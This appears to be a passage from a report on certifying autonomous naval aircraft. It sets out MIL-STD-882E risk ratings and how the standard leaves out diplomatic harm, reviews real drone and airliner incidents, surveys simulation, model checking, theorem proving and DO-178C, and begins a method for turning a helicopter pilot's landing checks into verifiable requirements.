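Some of these entries conflict. A fixed rule for turning, approved by the Navy, partly answers Matthias and Sparrow by making the aircraft more predictable, but it also strengthens the contractor's defence against the families. A detailed list of known dangers makes a senior officer's consent better informed, and it also gives the other state's lawyers proof that the United States knew the risk when it let the aircraft fly.

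## Rating the harm when an error can become an international incident

Certifiers ask for more evidence when an error could do more harm. American defence programmes rate that harm with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list the hazards, give each one a severity and a probability, and read off a risk level. An official must accept that risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. In the invented case, the surveillance aircraft's collision killed four people, so it would rate at the top of the severity scale. If the aircraft had crossed the border, missed the coastguard plane and flown home, the event might not appear in the ratings.

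The current version of MIL-STD-882E appears to be Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as active, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited the standard in a supplement of 1 May 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force, which maintains it, would draft a revision F only if the group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved. The ratings below come from the 2012 edition and are not among the Change 1 alterations that Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*.

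### Severity, probability and risk

| Severity | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
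| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A hazard belongs in a severity category if it meets any one of the category's criteria. The top category has no upper limit, so the loss of an airliner full of passengers gets the same rating as the loss of a $10 million drone in an empty sea.

Engineers then combine the severity with a probability. The figures in the next table are examples from an appendix to the standard, and a programme may set its own.

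| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to under 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to under 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to under 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

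A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. A programme cannot reach it through training or warnings.

These figures mean little until the programme states the exposure they refer to. For example, an unmanned aircraft worth more than $10 million that just meets NAVAIR's target for category 1 has a loss rate of one in 100,000 flight hours. The probability of loss per flight hour is 0.00001, which is Remote, so the risk is Serious. Over a hypothetical service life of 5,000 hours, the expected number of losses for the same aircraft is 0.05, which is Probable, so the risk is High. The standard requires the programme to document its numerical definitions, and anyone reading a rating should check them first.

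### How the standard treats software

Engineers can count how often a pump fails, but the Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control over the hardware. It combines that degree of control with the severity of the harm to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

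| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
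| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work. For index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If a programme leaves the work for index 1 unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks for formal acceptance of that risk.

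"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than it does for Costello. He would call a simple altitude hold automation, but it belongs in category 1 if nothing can correct it in time. Software that picks a landing site in an unfamiliar field could fall in category 3 if an operator must confirm the choice and independent backups exist.

The categories also limit what a programme gains by adding an operator. For a hazard that can kill, the index is 1 in both category 1 and category 2. Placing the surveillance aircraft in category 2 because its operator receives an alert, with 12 seconds to react, would therefore not reduce the work required.

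### A border crossing in which nobody is hurt

Suppose that the same unarmed aircraft, flying 15 nautical miles off the coast, turns to avoid a storm. It flies two miles into foreign airspace and leaves after four minutes. It hits nothing and lands undamaged. Suppose also that simulations suggest it will do this once every 500 flight hours, or ten times in a 5,000-hour life.

The standard defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or environmental damage. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. The crossing caused none of these harms, so by itself it is not a mishap, and an engineer could leave it out of the hazard records without breaking any rule.

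A cautious engineer might still record the border crossing. With no injury and no cost, its severity is Negligible. Ten crossings per aircraft make its probability Frequent, so the risk is Medium. That is the highest risk level possible for Negligible severity, so a fleet that crossed the border every day would get the same rating.

The result changes if the engineer also considers how the other state might respond. Assume that one crossing in 1,000 leads to a missile launch and the loss of an aircraft worth more than $10 million. With 10 crossings over the aircraft's life, the expected number of losses is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. The hazard is then Probable and Catastrophic, which makes the risk High. One could object that the standard covers unintentional losses, while a missile crew destroys an aircraft on purpose. Even if that objection fails, the High rating reflects the price of the aircraft.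 An $80,000 drone shot down in the same place, with the same political consequences, would still rate Medium.

The standard has no category for diplomatic or escalatory harm. Such harm can count only as a financial cost, and only in limited cases. The costs of a mishap should include known fines and penalties, but that doesn't cover a diplomatic protest, and a harmless border crossing doesn't qualify as a mishap at all.

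The omission affects the engineering as well as the paperwork. If the engineer rates the crossing as Negligible, the software that keeps the aircraft out of foreign airspace gets an index no stricter than 4. If the engineer decides that the software has nothing to do with safety, the index is 5 and the standard requires no tests of it. The route-planning code would probably be tested fully anyway, because it can also cause a collision. But the tests would then concentrate on collisions, and testers could finish them without learning how often the aircraft crosses a border.

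### The legal position of a naval aircraft abroad

The Chicago Convention classes aircraft in military, customs or police service as state aircraft, and most of its rules apply only to civil aircraft. A naval aircraft therefore needs no certificate from a civil regulator abroad. According to NAVAIR, the state is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, while the State Department or its foreign equivalent authorises the use of airspace.

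Military aircraft need permission to fly over another country's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, except when passing through international straits. Beyond it, they may fly without permission. This includes the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, although China and some other states object to foreign surveillance there.

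States must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aviation when they regulate their military aircraft. Pentagon rules require crews to follow international civil flight procedures where practical. If a mission doesn't allow this, the aircraft may fly under due regard, meaning it keeps itself clear of other traffic without relying on air traffic control. This usually requires clear weather, radar coverage with radio contact, or on-board equipment good enough to keep aircraft apart. Software that avoids traffic on such a flight carries out part of a legal duty.

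The duty to avoid other aircraft can conflict with the rule against entering foreign airspace. If an airliner approaches from seaward, the only safe turn may be towards the coast. A pilot would almost certainly make the turn and explain the intrusion later. Software will do the same only if somebody has ranked avoiding a collision above staying out of foreign airspace, or if its training happened to produce that ranking.

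Article 8 of the convention bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without special authorisation. It also requires governments to ensure that pilotless aircraft flying in regions open to civil traffic are controlled well enough to pose no danger to that traffic. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reads "pilotless" as covering both remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. It is uncertain whether the article binds military drones, because the convention as a whole excludes state aircraft. The uncertainty makes little practical difference over foreign territory, where military aircraft need permission anyway.

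The law protects a straying airliner much better than a straying military drone. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, killing 269 people. The airliner had strayed over Soviet territory, most probably because the crew had left the autopilot holding a heading and did not notice. The next year, governments amended the Chicago Convention to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Military aircraft have no equivalent protection.

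### Five incidents

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and the ship's crew mistook it for an attacking F-14. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

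The critical decision was to classify the radar contact as hostile. Software already helps with that task, and in this case the computer's data were more accurate than the crew's interpretation of them. Even an unarmed aircraft could contribute to such an attack by passing a wrong classification to an armed ship.

The consequences of the collision near Hainan on 1 April 2001 depended on where the damaged aircraft landed. A Chinese J-8 fighter intercepted a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the island, and the two collided, killing the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei. Each government blamed the other's aircraft. The American pilot regained control of the EP-3 and landed without permission at Lingshui, a Chinese military airfield. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the death and for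 the unauthorised landing. The United States got the aircraft back, disassembled, that July.

An autonomous aircraft could easily face the same choice. A routine that looks for the nearest suitable runway would pick Lingshui unless somebody had removed foreign bases from its list. The EP-3's pilot had 24 lives to save, but for an aircraft with nobody on board, ditching at sea would usually be better because it keeps the equipment out of foreign hands. The Navy could settle this with a fixed rule before take-off, so it would not need to trust the software's judgment.

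On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was about 18 nautical miles from the nearest Iranian coast, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace and ignored warnings. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. An Iranian commander said Iran had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people on board. If that is true, flying without a crew put fewer lives at risk but made an attack more likely.

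The important decisions here were how close to fly and whether to leave after a warning. Route-planning software could have to make both. Even perfect navigation might not have saved the drone, because the two governments disagreed about where it was.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the American account, they flew in front of it and dumped fuel on it for 30 to 40 minutes, until one of them struck its propeller. The operators brought the drone down in international waters. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had manoeuvred sharply and lost control. The United States published video from the drone two days later.

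Software would have to choose between holding a steady course, turning away and abandoning the mission. A sudden turn to avoid a fighter could cause a collision or look aggressive on the other side's video. The drone's own recording also gave the United States evidence to publish. A steady course is easier to defend than one nobody can explain.

The closest real parallel to the invented border crossing happened in Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025. About 20 Russian drones, many of them apparently unarmed decoys, entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down at least three, and several airports closed. Nobody died, but Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and on 12 September the alliance launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to reinforce its eastern flank. Polish leaders called the intrusion deliberate. Russia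 denied targeting Poland, and Belarus said electronic jamming had sent some drones off course.

If the Belarusian account is right for even a few of the drones, the important decision was what to do after losing a reliable position. The software could continue on its best estimate of where it was, turn back or come down. Leaving aside damage on the ground, the Polish intrusion would rate near the bottom of the American severity scale. The RQ-4 was valuable enough that its loss would fall in the same severity category as the downing of Iran Air 655.

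### Where the Navy weighs diplomatic harm

No naval or joint process appears to rate diplomatic harm as a property of an aircraft or its software, but several processes address it for particular missions. Diplomats negotiate permission for planned flights through foreign airspace. For reconnaissance close to foreign coasts, commands propose missions and senior officials in Washington approve them, weighing the intelligence they expect to gain against the likely reaction. The standing rules of engagement set out when commanders may use force and reserve some decisions for higher authority. The Joint Staff also has a method for rating risks to national interests, which it applies to strategies and plans.

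These judgments can be badly wrong. Navy planners rated the 1968 voyage of the intelligence ship USS Pueblo as minimal risk, largely because the ship would stay in international waters. North Korea seized the ship on 23 January, killed one sailor and held the other 82 crew members for 11 months. The planners had relied on the ship's legal position to predict how another government would behave.

There is still a good argument for leaving diplomatic harm to mission approval. An ally might respond to a border crossing with a telephone call and an adversary to the same crossing with a missile, for reasons unrelated to the software. Safety engineers have no data on how governments react and no training in predicting it. But the officials who approve a mission need the engineers to tell them how often the aircraft strays, how far, and under what conditions. A pilot can tell them how he or she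 would handle a storm near the border. With software, they have only what the programme measured, and MIL-STD-882E gives the programme little reason to measure how the aircraft strays.

The Pentagon has already widened the standard once, in Change 1, to cover civilian harm. This followed a 2022 action plan that called for weapons with features such as a planned abort after launch. The new definition covers casualties and damage to civilian objects from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities", so it would not apply to a peacetime border crossing. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, note that Pentagon policy also counts other serious effects on civilian life, but not "mere inconveniences". Change 1 did not alter the severity categories, but it lists civilian harm requirements among those that a programme should identify and write into its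 specifications. A later change could treat the risk of entering foreign airspace in the same way.

A naval programme could also change the severity table. The standard permits tailored definitions if the service formally approves them, and it has been tailored before, as in the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019). The programme might, for example, add a column that rates an armed exchange between states as Catastrophic, the seizure of an aircraft as Critical, a formal protest as Marginal and a private complaint as Negligible.

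If the harmless crossing is likely to bring a formal protest, it would then be rated Marginal. At ten crossings per aircraft, the risk would rise from Medium to Serious. For software in control category 1, the index would move from 4 to 3, so the programme would have to analyse the requirements and architecture and test the function in depth. The engineers would need diplomats' help to fill in the column, and its entries would vary by coast and year.

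## What existing verification methods show, and where they stop

MIL-STD-882E can oblige a programme to test its software in depth, but engineers must still choose how to test it, and certifiers must decide how much weight to give the results. They can use simulation, testing, model checking, theorem proving and DO-178C, a civil standard for software development. All of these work well when someone can state the correct behaviour exactly, as with a minimum distance from other aircraft, but they help much less with decisions for which a naval pilot would need judgment.

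### Simulation

Engineers simulate a flight by connecting the decision software to computer models of the aircraft, its sensors and its surroundings. For the invented collision, they could run thousands of encounters between the surveillance aircraft and a coastguard plane in an afternoon, changing the angle, speed and weather each time. Many of those encounters would be too dangerous to test in real flight. Simulation also exposes defects early, when they cost less to correct. Most of the proposals that Costello reviewed rely heavily on it.

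A clean set of simulation runs shows that the software behaved acceptably in those encounters, with those models. The certifier then needs a reason to trust the models. Engineers can connect real hardware to the simulation, or fly a few of the simulated cases, and compare the results. Costello notes that if the results differ, the model is invalid. If they agree, the certifier can reasonably trust the model for similar cases, but not for one in which a coastguard pilot does something the modellers never thought of. Costello concludes that simulation alone will not persuade naval officials to accept the risk.

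### Testing every case, or a sample

Some certification authorities, according to Costello, want a test of every possible state of an autonomous system. A state is one complete combination of the conditions that the software can face. Suppose that a decision depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the data link is working, whether another aircraft is within five miles and whether a border is within ten. The number of combinations is

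2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that ran 1,000 simulations a second would need about 35 years to try them all. With 41 conditions it would need 70 years, and with 50 it would need more than 35,000. Real aircraft also deal with speeds and distances, which can take far more than two values, and the order of events can matter as well.

The usual view is that verification doesn't require testing every case. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, rules out exhaustive testing as the main method. It suggests checking a simplified model of the system or running many simulated tests.

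If the 40 conditions fall into four groups of ten that do not affect one another, engineers can test each group separately. This reduces the total to 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs, which take about four seconds. The method works only if the groups are independent. Weather and traffic may not be, because a storm can push two aircraft into the same gap in the clouds.

Engineers can also choose the runs so that every pair of yes-or-no conditions appears in all four of its combinations at least once. For 40 conditions, nine runs are enough. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier researchers combined this kind of selection with random sampling to check software that monitors a system's health. Testing by pairs reliably catches a failure only if one or two conditions are enough to cause it. The invented accident required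 at least three: traffic approaching from seaward, a nearby coast and a misjudged course.

Random sampling requires no such assumption about causes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, regardless of the size of the state space. That chance drops to 5% when n is about 3/p, so three million runs without a failure, which take 50 minutes on the same computer, give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

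However, this figure holds only if the sample contains each kind of encounter about as often as the aircraft will meet it in service. Nobody has good data on how often foreign coastguard planes cross ahead of naval drones. An opponent who discovers that the software handles a rare encounter badly can also make that encounter happen more often.

Each run also needs a correct result to compare with. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues cite a study in which engineers found these results harder to obtain for off-nominal conditions than for normal operation. Naval certifiers most need evidence about off-nominal conditions, where they now rely on the pilot.

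### Model checking against the Rules of the Air

Model checking replaces the sample with a complete search of a simplified system. Engineers supply a model, which lists the states and the permitted steps between them, and a property written in formal logic. A program then explores every state that the model can reach. Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, describe three possible outcomes:

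- The search finishes without a violation, so the model always satisfies the property.
- The search finds a violation and produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to it.
- The search runs out of time or memory, so nobody knows whether the property holds.

A counterexample may reveal a fault in the aircraft, but it may also arise because the engineers wrote the property wrongly or built a poor model.

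In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues applied the method to a simple control system and part of the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air. According to Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, the study formalised three passages of the rules, which cover turning right when aircraft meet head-on, turning left near an aerodrome and getting permission to taxi. Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise the whole document, which is about 15,000 words long.

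A later study went further. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked the decision program of a simulated aircraft, which they called the Executive. They wrote properties for more of the Rules of the Air and added some for airmanship, which they drew from interviews with experts. For the head-on rule, the property was

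□(intruder believed present → ◇ emergency avoidance believed under way)

The square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually". In words, whenever the Executive has a record of an intruder on a collision course, it will at some point record that it has begun to avoid it. (The programming language calls such records beliefs.)

This formula leaves out much of the rule. It does not mention turning right, because Webster and colleagues assumed that the route planner would choose a right turn and the flight controls would follow it. It sets no deadline, so an aircraft that began to turn a minute too late would still satisfy it. They also assumed accurate sensors. If the detector missed the intruder, the Executive would have no record of it, and the formula would remain true even if the two aircraft collided.

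The same formula also had to represent two other rules, one requiring a commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision and the other forbidding flight dangerously close to other aircraft.

Webster and colleagues then added physical distances so that they could check a rule against flying within 500 ft of another aircraft. They modelled a single head-on encounter at constant altitude, with a sensor that detected any aircraft within 20,000 ft. They also had the checker vary the detection range from 16,700 to 20,000 ft in one-metre steps, which produced about 1,000 versions of the encounter. This is much stronger evidence about detection range than a few test flights could provide, but it doesn't cover an intruder that climbs or approaches from the side.

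The method found a real error when one property proved false for a version of the Executive. The team traced the cause, corrected the program and checked it again. Finding such errors may be the method's main benefit to a designer. A naval certifier would still need evidence that the sensors work, that the model matches the aircraft and that the list of properties is long enough. Webster and colleagues also assumed that a remote pilot could take control at any time, so their results do not cover an aircraft that must operate without one.

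### Theorem proving and separation from traffic

A theorem prover is a program that helps people write a mathematical proof and checks every step. It can cover infinitely many cases at once because the proof uses symbols in place of particular speeds and distances.

Separation from other traffic shows how this works. Let s be the position of another aircraft relative to one's own, and v its relative velocity. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, their distance after time t is |s + tv|. While they are closing, the distance is smallest at

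t = −(s · v) / |v|²

and the smallest distance, d, follows from

d² = |s|² − (s · v)² / |v|²

Suppose the other aircraft is 6 nautical miles ahead and 1 to the side, closing head-on at 600 knots. The formulas give a closest approach of 1 nautical mile, or about 6,076 ft, after 36 seconds. If the aircraft must stay at least 1,000 ft apart, they are safe as long as they hold their courses. A prover can confirm that the formulas are correct for every position and velocity, while a simulation can only test examples.

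The formal methods group at NASA's Langley Research Center has done this for much harder cases, including aircraft on curved paths, using a prover called PVS. The group also helped define "well clear", the volume of airspace that an unmanned aircraft must keep free of other traffic. It developed DAIDALUS, a formally verified method for detecting and avoiding aircraft, which is part of NASA's prototype autonomy software, ICAROUS.

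The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. In the example, the theorem is still true but no longer applies if the other pilot turns during the 36 seconds, or if a sensor puts the other aircraft a mile from its real position. Costello lists further difficulties from the literature: people have to do part of the work by hand, proofs tend to cover only parts of a system, and computers round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Because of this rounding, a program could accept a separation just below the limit even though the mathematics is correct.

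Correct parts can still work badly together, so Humphrey and Muñoz applied model checking to ICAROUS. They modelled three components, including the decision-making component, and used the model to identify a known problem and propose a fix. To keep the model small, they fixed the length of the flight plan and left out the component that monitors other traffic. For a naval certifier, the proofs and the model checking give good evidence about separation, but they do not show that the whole aircraft will behave well.

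### DO-178C and the development process

DO-178C is a standard for developing airborne software. The FAA recognised it in July 2013 as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that such software meets airworthiness rules. It assigns software to one of five levels, A to E, according to how badly a failure could affect the aircraft. At the higher levels, developers have to link each requirement to the design, the code and the tests, and explain any code that isn't linked to a requirement. Costello compares these links with the artifacts that naval officials need.

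Level A requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a single decision with 40 independent conditions, a team may need only 41 tests, instead of the 1.1 trillion needed to try every combination. The requirement is a sensible way to find untested code, but it does not provide an estimate of how often the software will fail in flight.

The resulting record shows that the developers built what the requirements described. If the requirements for the surveillance aircraft never mentioned a border, the company could follow DO-178C perfectly and still deliver software that ignores borders. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards offered little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. Machine-learned software also needs its own standards, because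 engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular numerical weights.

### Numerical rules and judgment tasks

Costello and Xu observe that most work on certifying autonomy uses "black and white" rules, such as lateral and vertical separation from traffic. An aircraft can check these rules against data it already has, for example from the other aircraft's transponder. A judgment task such as choosing a landing site has no agreed answer on which to base a formal property or a pass mark.

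Webster and colleagues ran into this difficulty with airmanship. They formalized the requirement that the commander must pay attention to air traffic control as a requirement that the Executive repeatedly check the air traffic control subsystem for new messages. A pilot who did only that would fail a check flight, because paying attention also means noticing when an instruction makes no sense.

Sogokon and colleagues describe how a team at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, turned a driver's duty of "reasonable care" into five mathematically defined rules for self-driving cars, such as not hitting anyone from behind. Critics objected that the rules focused on keeping the car from causing accidents and did too little to make it avoid accidents that others cause. Proving that the car follows the rules would not settle whether they are adequate. Sogokon and colleagues add that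 nobody can yet formalise requirements that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do.

Good judgment sometimes requires breaking a rule. Webster and colleagues accept that the safest action may be to ignore one of the Rules of the Air, and Fisher and colleagues give the example of driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. If engineers proved that the surveillance aircraft would never enter foreign airspace, they would also have proved that it would not enter even to avoid hitting an airliner.

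Formal methods can still apply to part of a judgment task if engineers break that part into conditions that software can check, as Costello and Xu did for landing in an unprepared zone. Choosing the conditions and deciding whether the sensors have measured them correctly require judgment.

### The 2015 working group

The Pentagon had recognised most of these problems before Costello began his research. In 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priorities for research investment, and officials then set up a working group on how to test, verify and validate it. Its members came from the services' main research laboratories and test organisations. In 2015 the group named four challenges:

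- **State-space explosion.** The number of possible cases grows too fast for anyone to test them all.
- **Unpredictable environments.** Designers cannot list everything that the aircraft will meet.
- **Emergent behaviour.** Parts that work correctly on their own can produce unexpected behaviour together.
- **Human-machine communication.** People and software have to understand each other's intentions, which a 12-second alert hardly allows.

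A Pentagon strategy document from the same year called testing all states and inputs "an unachievable goal". The working group also listed six gaps. Costello judged in 2020 that nobody had fully closed them, and later work suggests that progress since then has been uneven.

| Gap in 2015 | What it means | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable requirements | Nobody has stated the correct behaviour in a form that a test can check | Good for numerical rules, little for "reasonable" behaviour |
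| Standards for models, design and interfaces | Teams cannot easily combine or compare their work | Some, as new guidelines have appeared |
| Means of testing autonomy | Existing test methods assume a pilot or operator | Some, through faster simulation and formal methods |
| Making up for brittle software | No operator is there to step in when the software meets something it cannot handle | Little |
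| Verification during flight | Nothing checks the software's behaviour once it is in service | The most, through run-time assurance |
| Reuse of evidence | Each new version or aircraft needs much of the work again | Little |

Progress on verification during flight is recent. Neogi, Young and Dill explain in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* that computer scientists have long used run-time assurance, but that it was only then being formalised for airworthiness approval. Run-time assurance also does little to make up for the missing operator. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor detects that a car's brakes have weakened, but somebody still has to decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to safer roads.

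The evidence for new standards is less direct. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues surveyed engineers in 2019 and published the results in 2025. They report that guidelines for developing and verifying autonomous systems came out several years after the survey, so the results cannot show whether the guidelines have changed what engineers do. The team is repeating the survey.

ICAROUS shows why evidence is hard to reuse. Its designers can add a verified module without repeating its proofs, but they have to recheck how the modules work together.

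### How well the criticism of earlier work holds up

Costello and Xu had three main criticisms of earlier research on certifying autonomy: most of it dealt with small aircraft or with abstract methods for large ones, each study covered only one or two parts of the verification process, and most researchers had not consulted the officials who would have to accept the evidence. They exempted NASA Langley but noted that its work also concerned numerical rules.

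Costello also objected that some of this work set too low a standard for military use. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster discuss robots that work where people cannot safely go. Costello argued that a wrong decision in a toxic environment would probably mean losing only the robot, whereas a military operator is trusted with an aircraft whose error could cause an international incident. He found nothing in their review about who would be accountable for such an error.

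The complaint about small aircraft still applies to some later work. NASA originally designed ICAROUS for small unmanned aircraft, though researchers now also use it to simulate air taxis. Neogi and colleagues use a small drone on a short flight as their example. But a proof about two aircraft on straight courses holds equally for a 2 kg drone and a 20-tonne tanker, provided that each can fly the manoeuvres the proof assumes. Flight hours and simulation results transfer to large aircraft much less easily, because large aircraft turn, climb and fail differently.

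Later studies still cover only parts of the process. Humphrey and Muñoz examined three components, and Leahy and colleagues deliberately left out validation, evidence collection and certification. These limits need not be faults, since they keep the problem manageable, which is also why Costello and Xu confined themselves to one mission. But a certifier needs a case for a whole aircraft, and nobody has shown how to build one from these partial results.

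The later papers do somewhat better at involving officials. The group behind Leahy and colleagues' paper has members from industry, universities and government, including an author who works at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory. But government researchers do not sign flight clearances. An airworthiness official could have told the group which evidence would change a decision and which would only add paperwork.

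### Too little evidence, or a missing situation

When a certifier finds the evidence inadequate, the remedy depends on why. Suppose the surveillance aircraft has flown 3,000 simulated encounters with crossing traffic near a coast without a collision. By the earlier calculation, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision. If the fleet meets such traffic 200 times a year, that still allows for up to one collision every five years on average. This evidence is far too weak for an accident that could kill a foreign crew and start a crisis.

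More testing can solve that problem. Three million runs without a collision would reduce the figure to one collision in 5,000 years, if the simulation is realistic and the encounters are typical. The programme manager can estimate the cost of the extra runs, and the certifier can decide whether they are worth it.

More testing would not help if the severity ratings had led the engineers to look only for collisions. Every run would still count as a pass, even if the aircraft had turned into foreign airspace in half of them. Model checking and theorem proving would also miss these incursions, because the separation rule would still hold.

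This kind of omission is also harder to see, because the test report gives the number of runs but not the situations that nobody thought of. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers cannot model aspects of the world they do not know about, so some omissions will survive any review. Many others would be obvious to a pilot who had flown near that coast. Before looking at the pass rate, a certifier could ask such a pilot to read the list of tested situations.

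## Turning a pilot's judgment into requirements that can be checked

A pilot can identify situations that the testers missed, but someone still has to specify what the aircraft should do in them. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) called the problem of establishing specifications for autonomous systems "unclear and underexplored". Costello proposed a method for the Navy and tried it on a helicopter that has to choose its own landing spot. The method turned much of the pilot's procedure into yes-or-no checks, but left the hardest judgments in the assumptions behind those checks.

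### The eight steps

Costello discussed the method with naval certification officials, who agreed that it was a possible way to certify autonomy but have not adopted it as a procedure. It has eight steps:

1. Define the requirements that a pilot now meets, together with certification officials, testers and the officers who qualify pilots. Write a specification from them.
2. Define the clearance envelope and the predetermined behaviour to which the aircraft reverts at its edge.
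3. Analyse the specification to check that it meets the requirements.
4. Write a protocol, or set of control laws, that developers can trace back to the specification.
5. Run a limited set of simulations to reduce the risk of flight testing.
6. Design the flight tests.
7. Carry out developmental and operational test.
8. Report the tests in full.

Costello and Xu carried out the first four steps for the H-60, a large helicopter that the Navy and Marine Corps land in unprepared zones, from open fields beside highways to gaps between city buildings. For the last three steps, Costello used flight tests of another helicopter with its own decision software. That helicopter managed the task under controlled conditions but not in situations that nobody had anticipated.

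### What the pilot checks

Naval helicopter pilots prepare for such a landing with a procedure called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

- Size: From about 200 ft above the ground, the pilot judges whether the helicopter will fit and which objects matter. The rotor wash may blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the helicopter can tip it over.
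- Slope: On sloping ground, one side of the landing gear touches first and can become a pivot around which the helicopter rolls over.
- Wind: An aeroplane landing at 100 knots may tolerate a crosswind of 30 knots, while a helicopter's limit may be 5 to 10. The wind often shifts near the ground in ways that are hard to foresee from above, so the pilot keeps checking it.
- Elevation: The engines perform worse at higher altitudes, and military helicopters are heavy for their power.
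- Escape route: The pilot picks a way out before starting the approach, in case a vehicle or an animal enters the zone. If there is no way out, crews abandon some low-priority missions, which implies that they might continue with an urgent one.
- Power: The pilot compares the available power with what the helicopter needs to hover, both close to the ground and higher up, where hovering takes more power.

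Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers over several sessions and followed junior pilots through qualification. Costello also observed three oral boards. Some questions had answers that a candidate could memorise, such as an oil pressure limit. The more senior board members described a situation and asked what the candidate would do. One commanding officer likes to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question with no right answer. The requirements Costello and Xu wrote follow SWEEP, and none corresponds to a question like that.

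### From requirements to a protocol

Costello and Xu arranged the task as a state machine, a list of the stages the software can be in and the events that move it from one to another.

| State | What the software does | If the check succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start | Checks that it has more fuel than it needs to return to a safe landing area | Go to B | Return to base |
| B. Check the zone | Picks a zone and runs the SWEEP checks | Go to C | Go to A |
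| C. Plan the approach | Builds a safe route to a hover point above the zone | Go to D | Go to A |
| D. Approach | Keeps checking SWEEP on the way to the hover point | Go to E | Fly the escape route, then go to A |
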